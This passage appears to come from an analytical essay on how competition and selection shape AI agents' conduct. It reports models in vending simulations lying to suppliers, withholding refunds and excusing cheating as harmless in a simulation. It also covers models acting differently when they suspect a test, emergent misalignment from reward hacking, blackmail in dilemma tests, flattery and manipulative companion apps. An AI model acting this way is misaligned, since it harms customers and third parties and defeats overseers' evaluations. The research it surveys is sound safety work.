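The models often suspect that they are in a simulation, and sometimes use this to excuse their conduct. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". By this reasoning, cheating simulated customers is no worse than robbing a bank in a video game.

Andon Labs' co-founder replied, according to Retail Systems, that people know when they are playing a game, but it is less clear that models can reliably tell a simulation from reality. Tests of Opus 4.6 by the UK government's AI Security Institute support this. When shown a test conversation and a real one, the model correctly identified the test 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and mistook the real conversation for the test the other 20%. A model that cheats only when it believes it is in a simulation would still sometimes cheat real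 people.

A model can also behave better because it suspects it is in a simulation. Opus 4.8 sometimes held back because of penalties the designers might have programmed in. So we can't assume that a model would behave better in a real business. It might behave worse if it thought nobody was watching.

### Why Opus 5 did well in its developer's audit

*Introducing Claude Opus 5* seems to contradict the Arena results. It says that an automated audit by Anthropic found Opus 5 to be the company's most aligned model to date, with the lowest rates of deceptive behavior. Within days, the press reported that the model had invented quotes and withheld customers' refunds.

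Both findings can be true, because they may concern lies to different people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, describes an audit in which two AI investigators carried out about 2,900 investigations and scored the model's behavior on many scales. The section on dishonesty deals with misleading users, and defines user deception as "unprompted intentional deception of human users". In the vending business, the agent lies to suppliers, customers and rivals, none of whom is its user. The instruction to do what it takes might also count as prompting. If Anthropic audited Opus 5 in the same way, a model that lied to every supplier could still get an excellent score for honesty toward users, although the audit's broader measures of harmful behavior might pick up some of the lying.

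The same gap had appeared before. Anthropic's audit rated Opus 4.6 about the same as its predecessor on deception toward the user, while Andon Labs saw more misconduct than in earlier models. Mythos 5 scored about as well as or better than recent Claude models on honesty, while Fable 5 lied to a supplier. The two kinds of test agreed on Opus 4.8. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi writes that the model's system card showed improved honesty, especially when the model worked as an agent.

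The same blogger offers another explanation in *Claude Opus 5*, a post on the model's welfare and alignment tests. There, thezvi suspects that the model's good results show mainly that it is "the best test taker". A model that had learned to do whatever each test rewards would behave well in the audit, which rewards good conduct, and put profit first in the vending simulation, which rewards money. The results don't show whether Opus 5 did this or whether it is honest with its users and careless about everyone else.

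### What a buyer would have chosen

A firm that picked its agent by balance alone would have chosen Opus 4.6 in February, Opus 4.7 in early June and Opus 5 in late July if it had used the single-player rankings. All three lied to suppliers and withheld refunds. If it had used the Arena results, it would have chosen GPT-5.5 in June and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, each of which had a cleaner record than the Claude models it beat. Choosing by balance alone will therefore sometimes favor the less scrupulous model, and which model wins can depend on whether the test includes rivals.

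Choosing once among three models can't shift a trait very far. The best of three scores on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so even if ruthlessness correlated with profit at 0.3, the winner would be only about 0.25 standard deviations more ruthless than the average model. But every customer who chooses the top model in the same ranking gets the same model, with any tendency it has to withhold refunds.

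## Tests of whether AI models have lasting traits that screening can detect

A model's habit of withholding refunds in a vending simulation matters to real customers only if the model keeps the habit in real work. If agents win a contest partly because of how they behave in it, then

shift on the job = shift in the contest × correlation between conduct in the contest and conduct on the job.

If the winners are 0.8 standard deviations more ruthless than average during the contest, and the correlation between ruthlessness in the contest and ruthlessness on the job is 0.5, they will be 0.4 standard deviations more ruthless than average on the job. If the correlation is zero, the winners will be no more ruthless than average on the job, even if the contest rewards only ruthlessness.

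### What models say about themselves and what they do

The easiest way to look for lasting traits is to give a model a personality questionnaire. Most researchers use one that measures the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). The scores look stable. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports 20 measurements each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5. The three models averaged 4.24, 4.27 and 4.27 for agreeableness on a five-point scale, while people average 3.66, with a standard deviation of 0.72. If these scores reflected how the models behave, a firm that wanted a less agreeable agent would find almost no difference among the three.

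But the scores are a poor guide to how a model behaves. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires and then tasks adapted from psychology, such as a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behavior were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction seen in people, about what chance would give. Telling a model to play an agreeable person greatly raised its agreeableness score but had no clear effect on how often it gave in to a user's opinion. The largest Qwen model did better than chance, with 82% of its links in the human direction.

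The Big Five may be too broad, since they predict specific behavior only weakly in people too. Some of the same researchers therefore asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions in the task itself, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, 2026). They ran each model under many settings, varying the system prompt and the randomness of its output, and checked whether the settings that changed a model's answers also changed its behavior.

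| Task | Answers and behavior, same conversation | Answers and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior with and without the questions in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Giving in to a user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Stereotyped word associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

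All the figures are correlations. When a model had just answered questions about giving in to users, its behavior matched its answers, but the link disappeared when the task was in a new conversation. The questions had worked as a kind of instruction. Stereotyping was by far the most stable behavior, but the more firmly a model said it intended to avoid bias, the more bias it showed. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clear positive link overall between answers and behavior when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. Big Five scores did not predict behavior in either case.

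"Honesty" in this study means reporting confidence accurately and consistently, which is quite different from telling a supplier the truth. Still, the last column gives the kind of correlation that the formula needs. A shift of 0.8 in a contest would become 0.36 on the job if conduct toward suppliers carried over as well as honesty about confidence did, and would disappear if it carried over as badly as giving in to users did.

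Models' descriptions of themselves matched their behavior poorly even when the questions were written for AI models rather than people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new questions about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary replies. The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the raters' judgments averaged 0.09, and only wordiness showed much of a link (0.40). Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while raters found it slightly more guarded.

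The same raters did find differences between models, and their ratings of caution were fairly reliable, so selection has something to act on. Suppose a firm wants the most cautious tenth of the models on the market, a selection intensity of 1.76. The models' own answers about caution correlated with the raters' scores at −0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the firm would have no reason to expect a questionnaire to pick out more cautious models. On these figures, ratings of actual replies could correlate with true caution at up to about 0.78, so choosing by them could raise average caution by up to about 1.4 standard deviations.

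A questionnaire can also mislead about all models at once. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), all 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of an impulsiveness scale, but most chose the impulsive option more than half the time in scenarios based on the questionnaire's statements.

### Why the answers are unreliable

Some models lean toward one end of the scale whatever the question. Psychologists detect this in people by pairing opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, a worrier might answer 4 and 2. Someone who just likes high numbers might answer 4 and 4. The two tendencies can be separated:

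trait = 3 + (first answer − second answer) / 2

bias = (first answer + second answer) / 2 − 3.

The worrier has a trait score of 4 and no bias. The other person has a trait score of 3, the middle of the scale, and a bias of 1. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) applied this method to 56 models and 20,993 people. Bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models on the Big Five, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Five of the models answered every question with the same number.

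The most capable models had less of this bias, but it didn't disappear. A test made up mostly of ruthless statements would rate a model as ruthless if it favored high numbers. The bias also affected tasks in which models chose between gambles, because some models preferred an option for its label or position. Meyer and colleagues leave open the possibility that models have dispositions. Many of the questions, such as whether one likes going to parties, make little sense for an AI model, and better tests might detect dispositions.

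Models also answer personality questions in ways that make them look good. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) report that when GPT-4 was given 20 questions together instead of one at a time, its scores moved toward the more desirable end of every trait, by 1.2 human standard deviations on average. Five questions were enough for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 to identify a personality test more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect on its scores as asking five questions at once. Rewording every question in the negative cut the shift in scores by about half.

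The order of the questions matters for some models. Salecha and colleagues found that shuffling them made little difference. *CAPE* (2025) found the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, but the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed a good deal, especially when questions about the same trait were grouped together.

The situation described in the prompt can matter more. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports that models have a stable personality profile under neutral conditions, but this profile shifts when the prompt places them in a particular location or describes an event. The shifts were modest for models on their own but much larger for AutoGen, a system for building AI agents. AutoGen's conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several locations, compared with 4 to 6 points for CAMEL, a similar system. A profile measured in a plain chat may therefore be a poor guide to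 the profile of an agent built on the same model.

Prompts can change conduct too, although the personas that Han and colleagues tried barely changed it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents that had to share resources to survive, and used prompts to strengthen or weaken particular values. Weakening benevolence in all the agents made the population collapse quickly. Changes to the most influential values also led to deception and power-seeking. An instruction about what to value may affect such choices more directly than a personality description. Since copied agents keep most of their prompts, conduct can persist from one copy to the next even if the underlying model has no fixed character.

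### Whether bad conduct comes as a bundle

Rewarding a model for one kind of misconduct could lead to other kinds, as charging for tokens led to wrong answers in the arithmetic market. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and found the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

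In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, gave acceptable answers to more than 95% of the test questions before it was trained on bad advice. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, more than 40% of its answers were misaligned. Misaligned answers were usually most common on questions about safety and harm, but they also occurred on questions about everyday relationships.

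Competition usually gives an agent a score rather than thousands of examples to imitate. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of training by rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, whenever a grader judged its answer to be wrong. It too became more broadly misaligned, and the effect was stronger in a version without safety training.

Cheating for a reward had a narrower effect in the same research. When the OpenAI team trained models in a way that led them to exploit flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks, the models didn't become broadly malicious, but they deceived and sabotaged oversight more often. Brennan and colleagues cite a similar experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which models trained to exploit coding tests later behaved badly in unrelated safety tasks. An agent that learns to cheat suppliers because it is profitable might likewise start to deceive its owner.

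To see why the misconduct spreads, Wang and colleagues used a method that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, which usually represent recognizable ideas. Of about 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly influenced misalignment. The most important one seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the retrained models suppressed them. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models. This suggests that the model had already learned from ordinary text how a villain talks, and that rewarding one kind of bad behavior brought out the rest of the character.

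This bundle of traits is easy to undo, at least in the laboratory. Training on 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. The bundle also doesn't always appear. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained two small models on three kinds of harmful advice mixed with ordinary chat data, and only one of the six resulting models became clearly misaligned, in 18% of its answers. An agent that firms select by profit will normally do a lot of honest work alongside any cheating. Wang and colleagues found that the effect depends on the fraction of bad examples, so occasional cheating may cause less misalignment than these experiments suggest.

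The experiments are also better evidence about harm than about power-seeking. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They didn't count an answer in which the model merely said it wanted more power. Only about five of their 44 test questions dealt with power, and none gave the model a chance to take any real power.

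Misconduct can also pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a model trained on insecure code produced lists of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the rest could still make that model misaligned too. A developer who trains a new model on the output of a successful one may therefore pass on its faults, and reading the data won't necessarily reveal them.

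### Models trained toward dark traits

Another question is whether any bundle of bad conduct that models learn resembles the one psychologists measure in people. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 318 people a dark-trait questionnaire, moral dilemmas and games. They then fine-tuned seven AI models on other questionnaires, using the answers a perfect Machiavellian, narcissist or psychopath would give. The smallest training set had only 36 items. Half of the answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so the models couldn't succeed by agreeing with everything.

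| | Before training | Machiavellian | Psychopathic | Narcissistic | All three traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted harm that no moral theory in the test supports | 22% | 54% | 50% | 40% | 44% |
| Accepted harm for a greater good | 50% | 71% | 71% | 68% | 72% |
| Lies for gain, out of 3 chances | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.53 | 1.62 | 1.44 |
| Told a truth that helped someone else, out of 3 chances | 2.41 | 2.23 | 2.02 | 1.81 | 2.31 |

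Training on a few dozen answers about personality changed how the models handled dilemmas and lies that weren't in the training data. The traits also appeared together, and every version trained on a dark trait scored highest on Machiavellianism, including those trained to be narcissistic or psychopathic. Training on the opposite answers lowered the dark-trait scores.

The models' behavior matches that of antisocial people less closely than the paper says. Among the human participants, Machiavellianism was associated with accepting harm for a greater good, but hardly at all with accepting pointless harm, once the other measures were taken into account. In the models, Machiavellian training raised acceptance of pointless harm by 32 percentage points and of harm for a greater good by 22. The models look more like a caricature of a Machiavellian than like the people in the study. The narcissistic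 models lied the most, and narcissistic participants also tended to lie, but the formula for predicting narcissism from behavior failed when the researchers tested it on people it hadn't been fitted to.

The models made all these choices in short written exercises, with no money at stake and no business to run. The results show that someone can install dark traits in a model with little effort. The models never competed, so whether competition would also install those traits remains untested here.

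### Whether good conduct carries over

Developers hope that different kinds of good conduct also occur together. The best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of older Claude models. Its tests put an AI agent in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 did so after different kinds of extra training.

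| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% or less |

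Training on examples of an AI doing the right thing helped only a little, even when the situations closely resembled the tests. Explaining the reasons helped far more. The advice conversations in the last row worked with less than a twentieth of the text, even though a person faced the dilemma in them and the AI only gave advice. The quality of that advice mattered a great deal, as misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

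The advice also improved the model's behavior in a broader audit. Training on situations like the tests was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it had trained on.

Good conduct may also be a trait of the character a model plays more than of the model as a whole. In one test, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model then relies on what it has learned about AIs from other text, including science fiction. Training on stories about admirable AIs, together with documents about the constitution, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. Since businesses often give their agents names and roles, this weakness could matter in practice. It might also have affected the vending contests,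 where every agent had a human name.

What a model learns from examples of good conduct depends on its earlier training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values because they had first trained on different documents about how they should behave. Two models that behave alike in every example their developers have checked may therefore behave differently in a new situation.

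Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results on ethical advice, since Kutasov's team had to try many versions of the training data before finding one that generalized well, and the obvious approach failed.

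### Screening people and screening models

Job candidates try to make a good impression in interviews, and Machiavellian people are more willing than others to be dishonest in them, according to research that Schyns and colleagues cite. The candidates an employer most needs to detect may therefore also be the most likely to fake their answers. GPT-4 does something roughly similar when it answers personality tests in ways that make it look good, although it need not be trying to pass a screening.

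Models can also behave differently when they suspect a test, as in the vending simulation. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of real tasks, recognizes four tests out of five, and behaves well whenever it recognizes one. It will then cheat on 2% of tests. Running more tests would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. A gap can also arise without recognition if developers have trained the model on situations like the test. Someone who compared Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 on blackmail alone would have missed the difference in their conduct elsewhere. The contrast between Opus 5's excellent audit and its treatment of simulated suppliers is another reason not to rely on one kind of test.

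Testers can compare identical copies of a model in thousands of situations and look inside it, which no employer can do with a job candidate. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic-character feature distinguished the misaligned models from the normal ones, sometimes before the models' answers revealed the misalignment. But the researchers had deliberately created those misaligned models and knew which ones they were. The same feature might not be active in a model that cheats because cheating has been profitable, so checking for it could miss an agent that treats overcharging as ordinary business.

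In an October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, considered how far such evidence can be trusted. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. The review dealt with catastrophic harm, which is much more serious than misconduct such as unpaid refunds. A firm choosing an agent would normally have much less information than METR did, and few firms could run comparable tests themselves.

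## What users, buyers and developers have selected for in practice

Developers, buyers and users have been selecting among AI products for several years. The best evidence on what they have rewarded concerns one trait (flattery) and one kind of software (programs that set prices).

### How OpenAI came to release a flattering model

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 came out ahead in several tests before most users saw it. In training, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI later concluded that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

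OpenAI engineers made many versions of the ChatGPT update, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

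Such trials can detect very small preferences. Suppose that 250,000 people try each of two versions and about half of them return the next day. Chance would typically move the difference between the versions by about 0.14 percentage points, so the company could be confident that a half-point advantage was real. If the versions are otherwise similar, slightly more flattery could decide which one wins.

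The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off, because it praised users extravagantly and pushed too hard to keep them talking. OpenAI's guidelines discouraged flattery, and its rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, but OpenAI's release checks did not include one. The company gave more weight to the good test results and satisfied trial users than to the team's impressions, and released the update.

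ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the GPT‑4o update that made it more flattering. When one of them jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday night it had changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

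OpenAI's averaging of many users' quick reactions selected for flattery, while public complaints from a smaller number of users selected against it. A compliment may please the person who gets it, but people who compare their conversations can see that ChatGPT praises everyone lavishly.

The correction was only partial. OpenAI restored a version from March, which was among the recent updates that chief executive Sam Altman called "too sycophant-y and annoying". A less flattering default model, GPT-5, didn't arrive until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that nearly 50 people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and that three of them died. We can't tell how many of these crises flattery caused or worsened. At first OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for signs of distress, so it didn't know how common such cases were.

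A trial that averages everyone's reactions would probably have missed them too. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 250,000 users would include about 175 such people, too few to noticeably change the average rating even if the new version harmed them all.

### Users who wanted the old model back

Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. According to OpenAI (2026), some of them had asked for more time to adapt and preferred its warmth and conversational style. They wanted GPT-4o in general, not the April update.

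Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* reports that Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analyzed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week in August when the model went offline. More than a third of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% described it as a companion. People who post about losing a chatbot are probably far more attached to it than the average user, so these shares don't apply to users in general.

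OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and some users tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). By then only 0.1% of users chose the model each day. That share understates the demand for a warm chatbot, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o in the app and OpenAI had given its newer models more personality in response to complaints. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people.

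Competition made it harder for OpenAI to ignore these users. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The memo doesn't show that OpenAI made its models more flattering to reach that goal. One step OpenAI took was to let users choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

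### Whether people prefer flattering models

People often prefer flattery when they talk about their own lives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their past, and the chatbot either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who received approval rated themselves 13% more likely to use the chatbot again and trusted it more. They also became more convinced they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends.

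The experiment may exaggerate the appeal of flattery, because the critical chatbot was so harsh. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, it had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants also only predicted whether they would use the chatbot again, and nobody checked whether they did.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots: a flattering one, a challenging one, and a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. When asked to choose one to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering chatbot, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one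 were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

A user may not notice the downsides of that choice. In another study by the same team, each participant talked with one chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those with a flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Someone choosing after a short conversation could hardly foresee this effect, and might never connect it with the chatbot.

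*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found no demand for extra flattery. Its 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Before deciding, some talked with an ordinary chatbot and others with one instructed to flatter more. People found the more flattering version slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though the 1.5-point difference could be due to chance. A better model mattered more to them than a more flattering one, and they preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o by 5.6 points.

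The results are compatible if people like some flattery but no more than current models already give them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported what the user was already inclined to do. They also found that 54 other models all favored the user's side, with no clear increase since 2024. The selection formula assumes that each increase in a trait helps as much as the last. If users like a moderate amount best, selection raises the trait to that amount and then holds it there, so the market may have already selected for flattery and mostly stopped.

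Users' response to flattery also depends on the topic. In *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), one group of participants answered factual questions with help from a chatbot designed to flatter, and another used ordinary ChatGPT. The first group trusted their chatbot less and were less inclined to keep using it. They could check its answers, which is much harder to do with a one-sided verdict on a quarrel.

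Flattering advice can also do less damage than people expect. In a study by Conlon and Schwardmann, talking with an ordinary chatbot moved people away from their first inclination, probably because it raised points they had overlooked as well as flattering them. An extra-flattering version had no clear effect. Of the 249 researchers surveyed for the study, 82% had predicted that a flattering chatbot would push people further toward their first inclination. None of the decisions involved a participant's own friends or family, so the study doesn't contradict what Cheng and colleagues found about personal conflicts.

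### Companion apps and the moment of leaving

Apps that offer an AI friend or partner have a stronger reason to hold on to their users. They earn money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) notes that this income depends directly on how much people use them. The paper studies what happens when a user says goodbye. It finds that a substantial share of users announce that they are leaving, especially the more engaged ones. This gives an app a last chance to keep them.

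The researchers then examined whether popular apps answer these farewells with emotional pressure to prolong the conversation. For contrast, they included Flourish, an app they expected not to do this. Such replies can spread even if nobody intends to manipulate users. If a developer tests several farewell messages and keeps the one that leads to the most further conversation, that could be a message that makes people feel guilty. The number of extra messages doesn't show whether people stayed because they were enjoying themselves.

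Other evidence comes from the chat logs of heavy users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also lasted longer after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. But people already absorbed in a conversation may invite such messages. Choosing models by conversation length would favor romance or claims of sentience only if these make people stay.

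### How flattery differs from ruthlessness

A flattering chatbot gives way to the user, whereas the disagreeable people in Anderson's studies tended to intimidate others. It can still deceive the user it is supposed to serve, for example by praising a plan that it would criticize if someone else had proposed it, but the developer is the one who benefits. The chatbot studies also don't show any chatbot trying to gain control of money, passwords or other people.

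However, a model that agrees with its user can help that user harm others. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. When the models clearly took a side, they endorsed the act 47% of the time on average. Köbis and colleagues also found that models in the die game readily cheated for people who asked them to.

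Flattery can also harm the other person in a dispute, who has no say in which chatbot the user chooses. In some experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants imagined they were in the wrong in a conflict, read a reply to their side of the story, and wrote to the other person. They apologized or admitted fault in 75% of messages after a critical reply, but in only 50% after a flattering one.

### Gas stations that stopped undercutting each other

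Pricing software provides clearer evidence of harm to third parties. It became widely available to German gas stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines its effect on stations' margins, the gap between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays wholesale.

No public record shows which stations use the software, so the researchers looked for sudden shifts in how each station set its prices, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two such shifts appeared within four weeks. Well-managed stations might both adopt the software and earn more anyway. To account for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters can encourage adoption for reasons unrelated to any one station's manager.

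The table shows the results in Assad and colleagues' 2021 version of the paper.

| Local market | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No clear change |
| Two stations, one of which adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both of which adopt | 38% higher |

An earlier working paper by Assad put the last figure at 28%. The version accepted for publication, which also covers markets with three stations, puts it at almost 40%, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers. In the 2021 version, the margin rose by 3.2 cents a liter, from about 8.4 to 11.6. Prices rose by 4 cents a liter, so filling a 50-liter tank cost about 2 euros more.

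Margins rose because undercutting stopped being profitable. Suppose two stations each earn 11.6 cents a liter and share customers equally. One cuts its price by 1 cent and takes every customer until the other matches it, after which they share customers again at the lower price. If the lower price lasts for 24 hours, the cut raises the first station's profit only if the rival takes more than about two and a quarter hours to match it. A manager who checks prices twice a day may be that slow, but software can respond almost at once.

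The stations' behavior fits this explanation. Where both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. Margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted it, which suggests that the software needed time to learn that undercutting was unprofitable.

The researchers had no direct evidence that any company had broken competition law. Clark and Ershov explain that this kind of coordination develops without communication between competitors, and that adopting the software independently wouldn't be illegal in most countries. The software maximizes profit without taking account of what drivers pay, though it doesn't deceive anyone or aim to harm drivers. As in the price-setting models of delegation, it competes less aggressively with rivals, at customers' expense.

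The researchers inferred which stations used the software, so they may have misclassified some. German stations must report price changes in real time. The rule was meant to help drivers find cheap fuel, but it also lets software monitor rivals perfectly, so the effect could be smaller in markets where firms can't see each other's prices so easily.

### What buyers of pricing software want

Companies that sell pricing software promise profit. Clark and Ershov found that margins rose by roughly 15% among adopters overall, which they note is in line with the gains developers claim. Developers also say that a large majority of their customers let the software run without human intervention. An owner who does this never has to decide to charge drivers more, much as the principals in Hamman's experiments never had to ask an agent to be mean.

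Profit-seeking buyers won't favor the software in every market, though. A gas station gained nothing on average if its rivals didn't also use the software, so an owner who tried it for a few months might have seen no reason to keep it. A brand with hundreds of stations could more easily notice the gain, because some of its stations had rivals that used the software too. How fast such software spreads may therefore depend on the size of its buyers.

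People's reluctance to hand over decisions can also slow it down. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. Adoption rates ranged from 45% to 86%, and there was only limited evidence that the algorithms helped firms collude. If two competing firms decide independently, both adopt 20% of the time at the lowest rate and 74% at the highest. If prices rise only when every firm has adopted, as at the gas stations, a few holdouts can protect customers for a while.

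### Developers who accepted a cost

Developers sometimes turn away business to reduce harm. Before ChatGPT existed, the companion app Replika used OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some OpenAI employees thought this was too risky, while others wanted to let adults do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

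Replika kept operating without OpenAI and was among the apps in the 2025 study of farewells. A product can stay on the market despite one supplier's caution if others are willing to meet the demand.

The stakes were higher with GPT-5 because OpenAI made it the default for everyone. In a comparison by the nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University, it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. But Turley said it wasn't connecting with users. In the same month, Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and OpenAI planned to lift its ban on erotic conversations for adults. OpenAI's stated reason was that the risks had fallen, but the timing suggests that competition also made it harder to stay cautious.

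A developer could also deliberately limit what a model can do, for example by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data and accepting a lower score on hacking tests. That wouldn't make the model less willing to do harm, and an agent that is worse at hacking could still lie to a supplier.

### Lawsuits and investigations

Legal risk can make misconduct unprofitable. An owner who cares only about money will let an agent cause harm when

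gain from the harm > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty.

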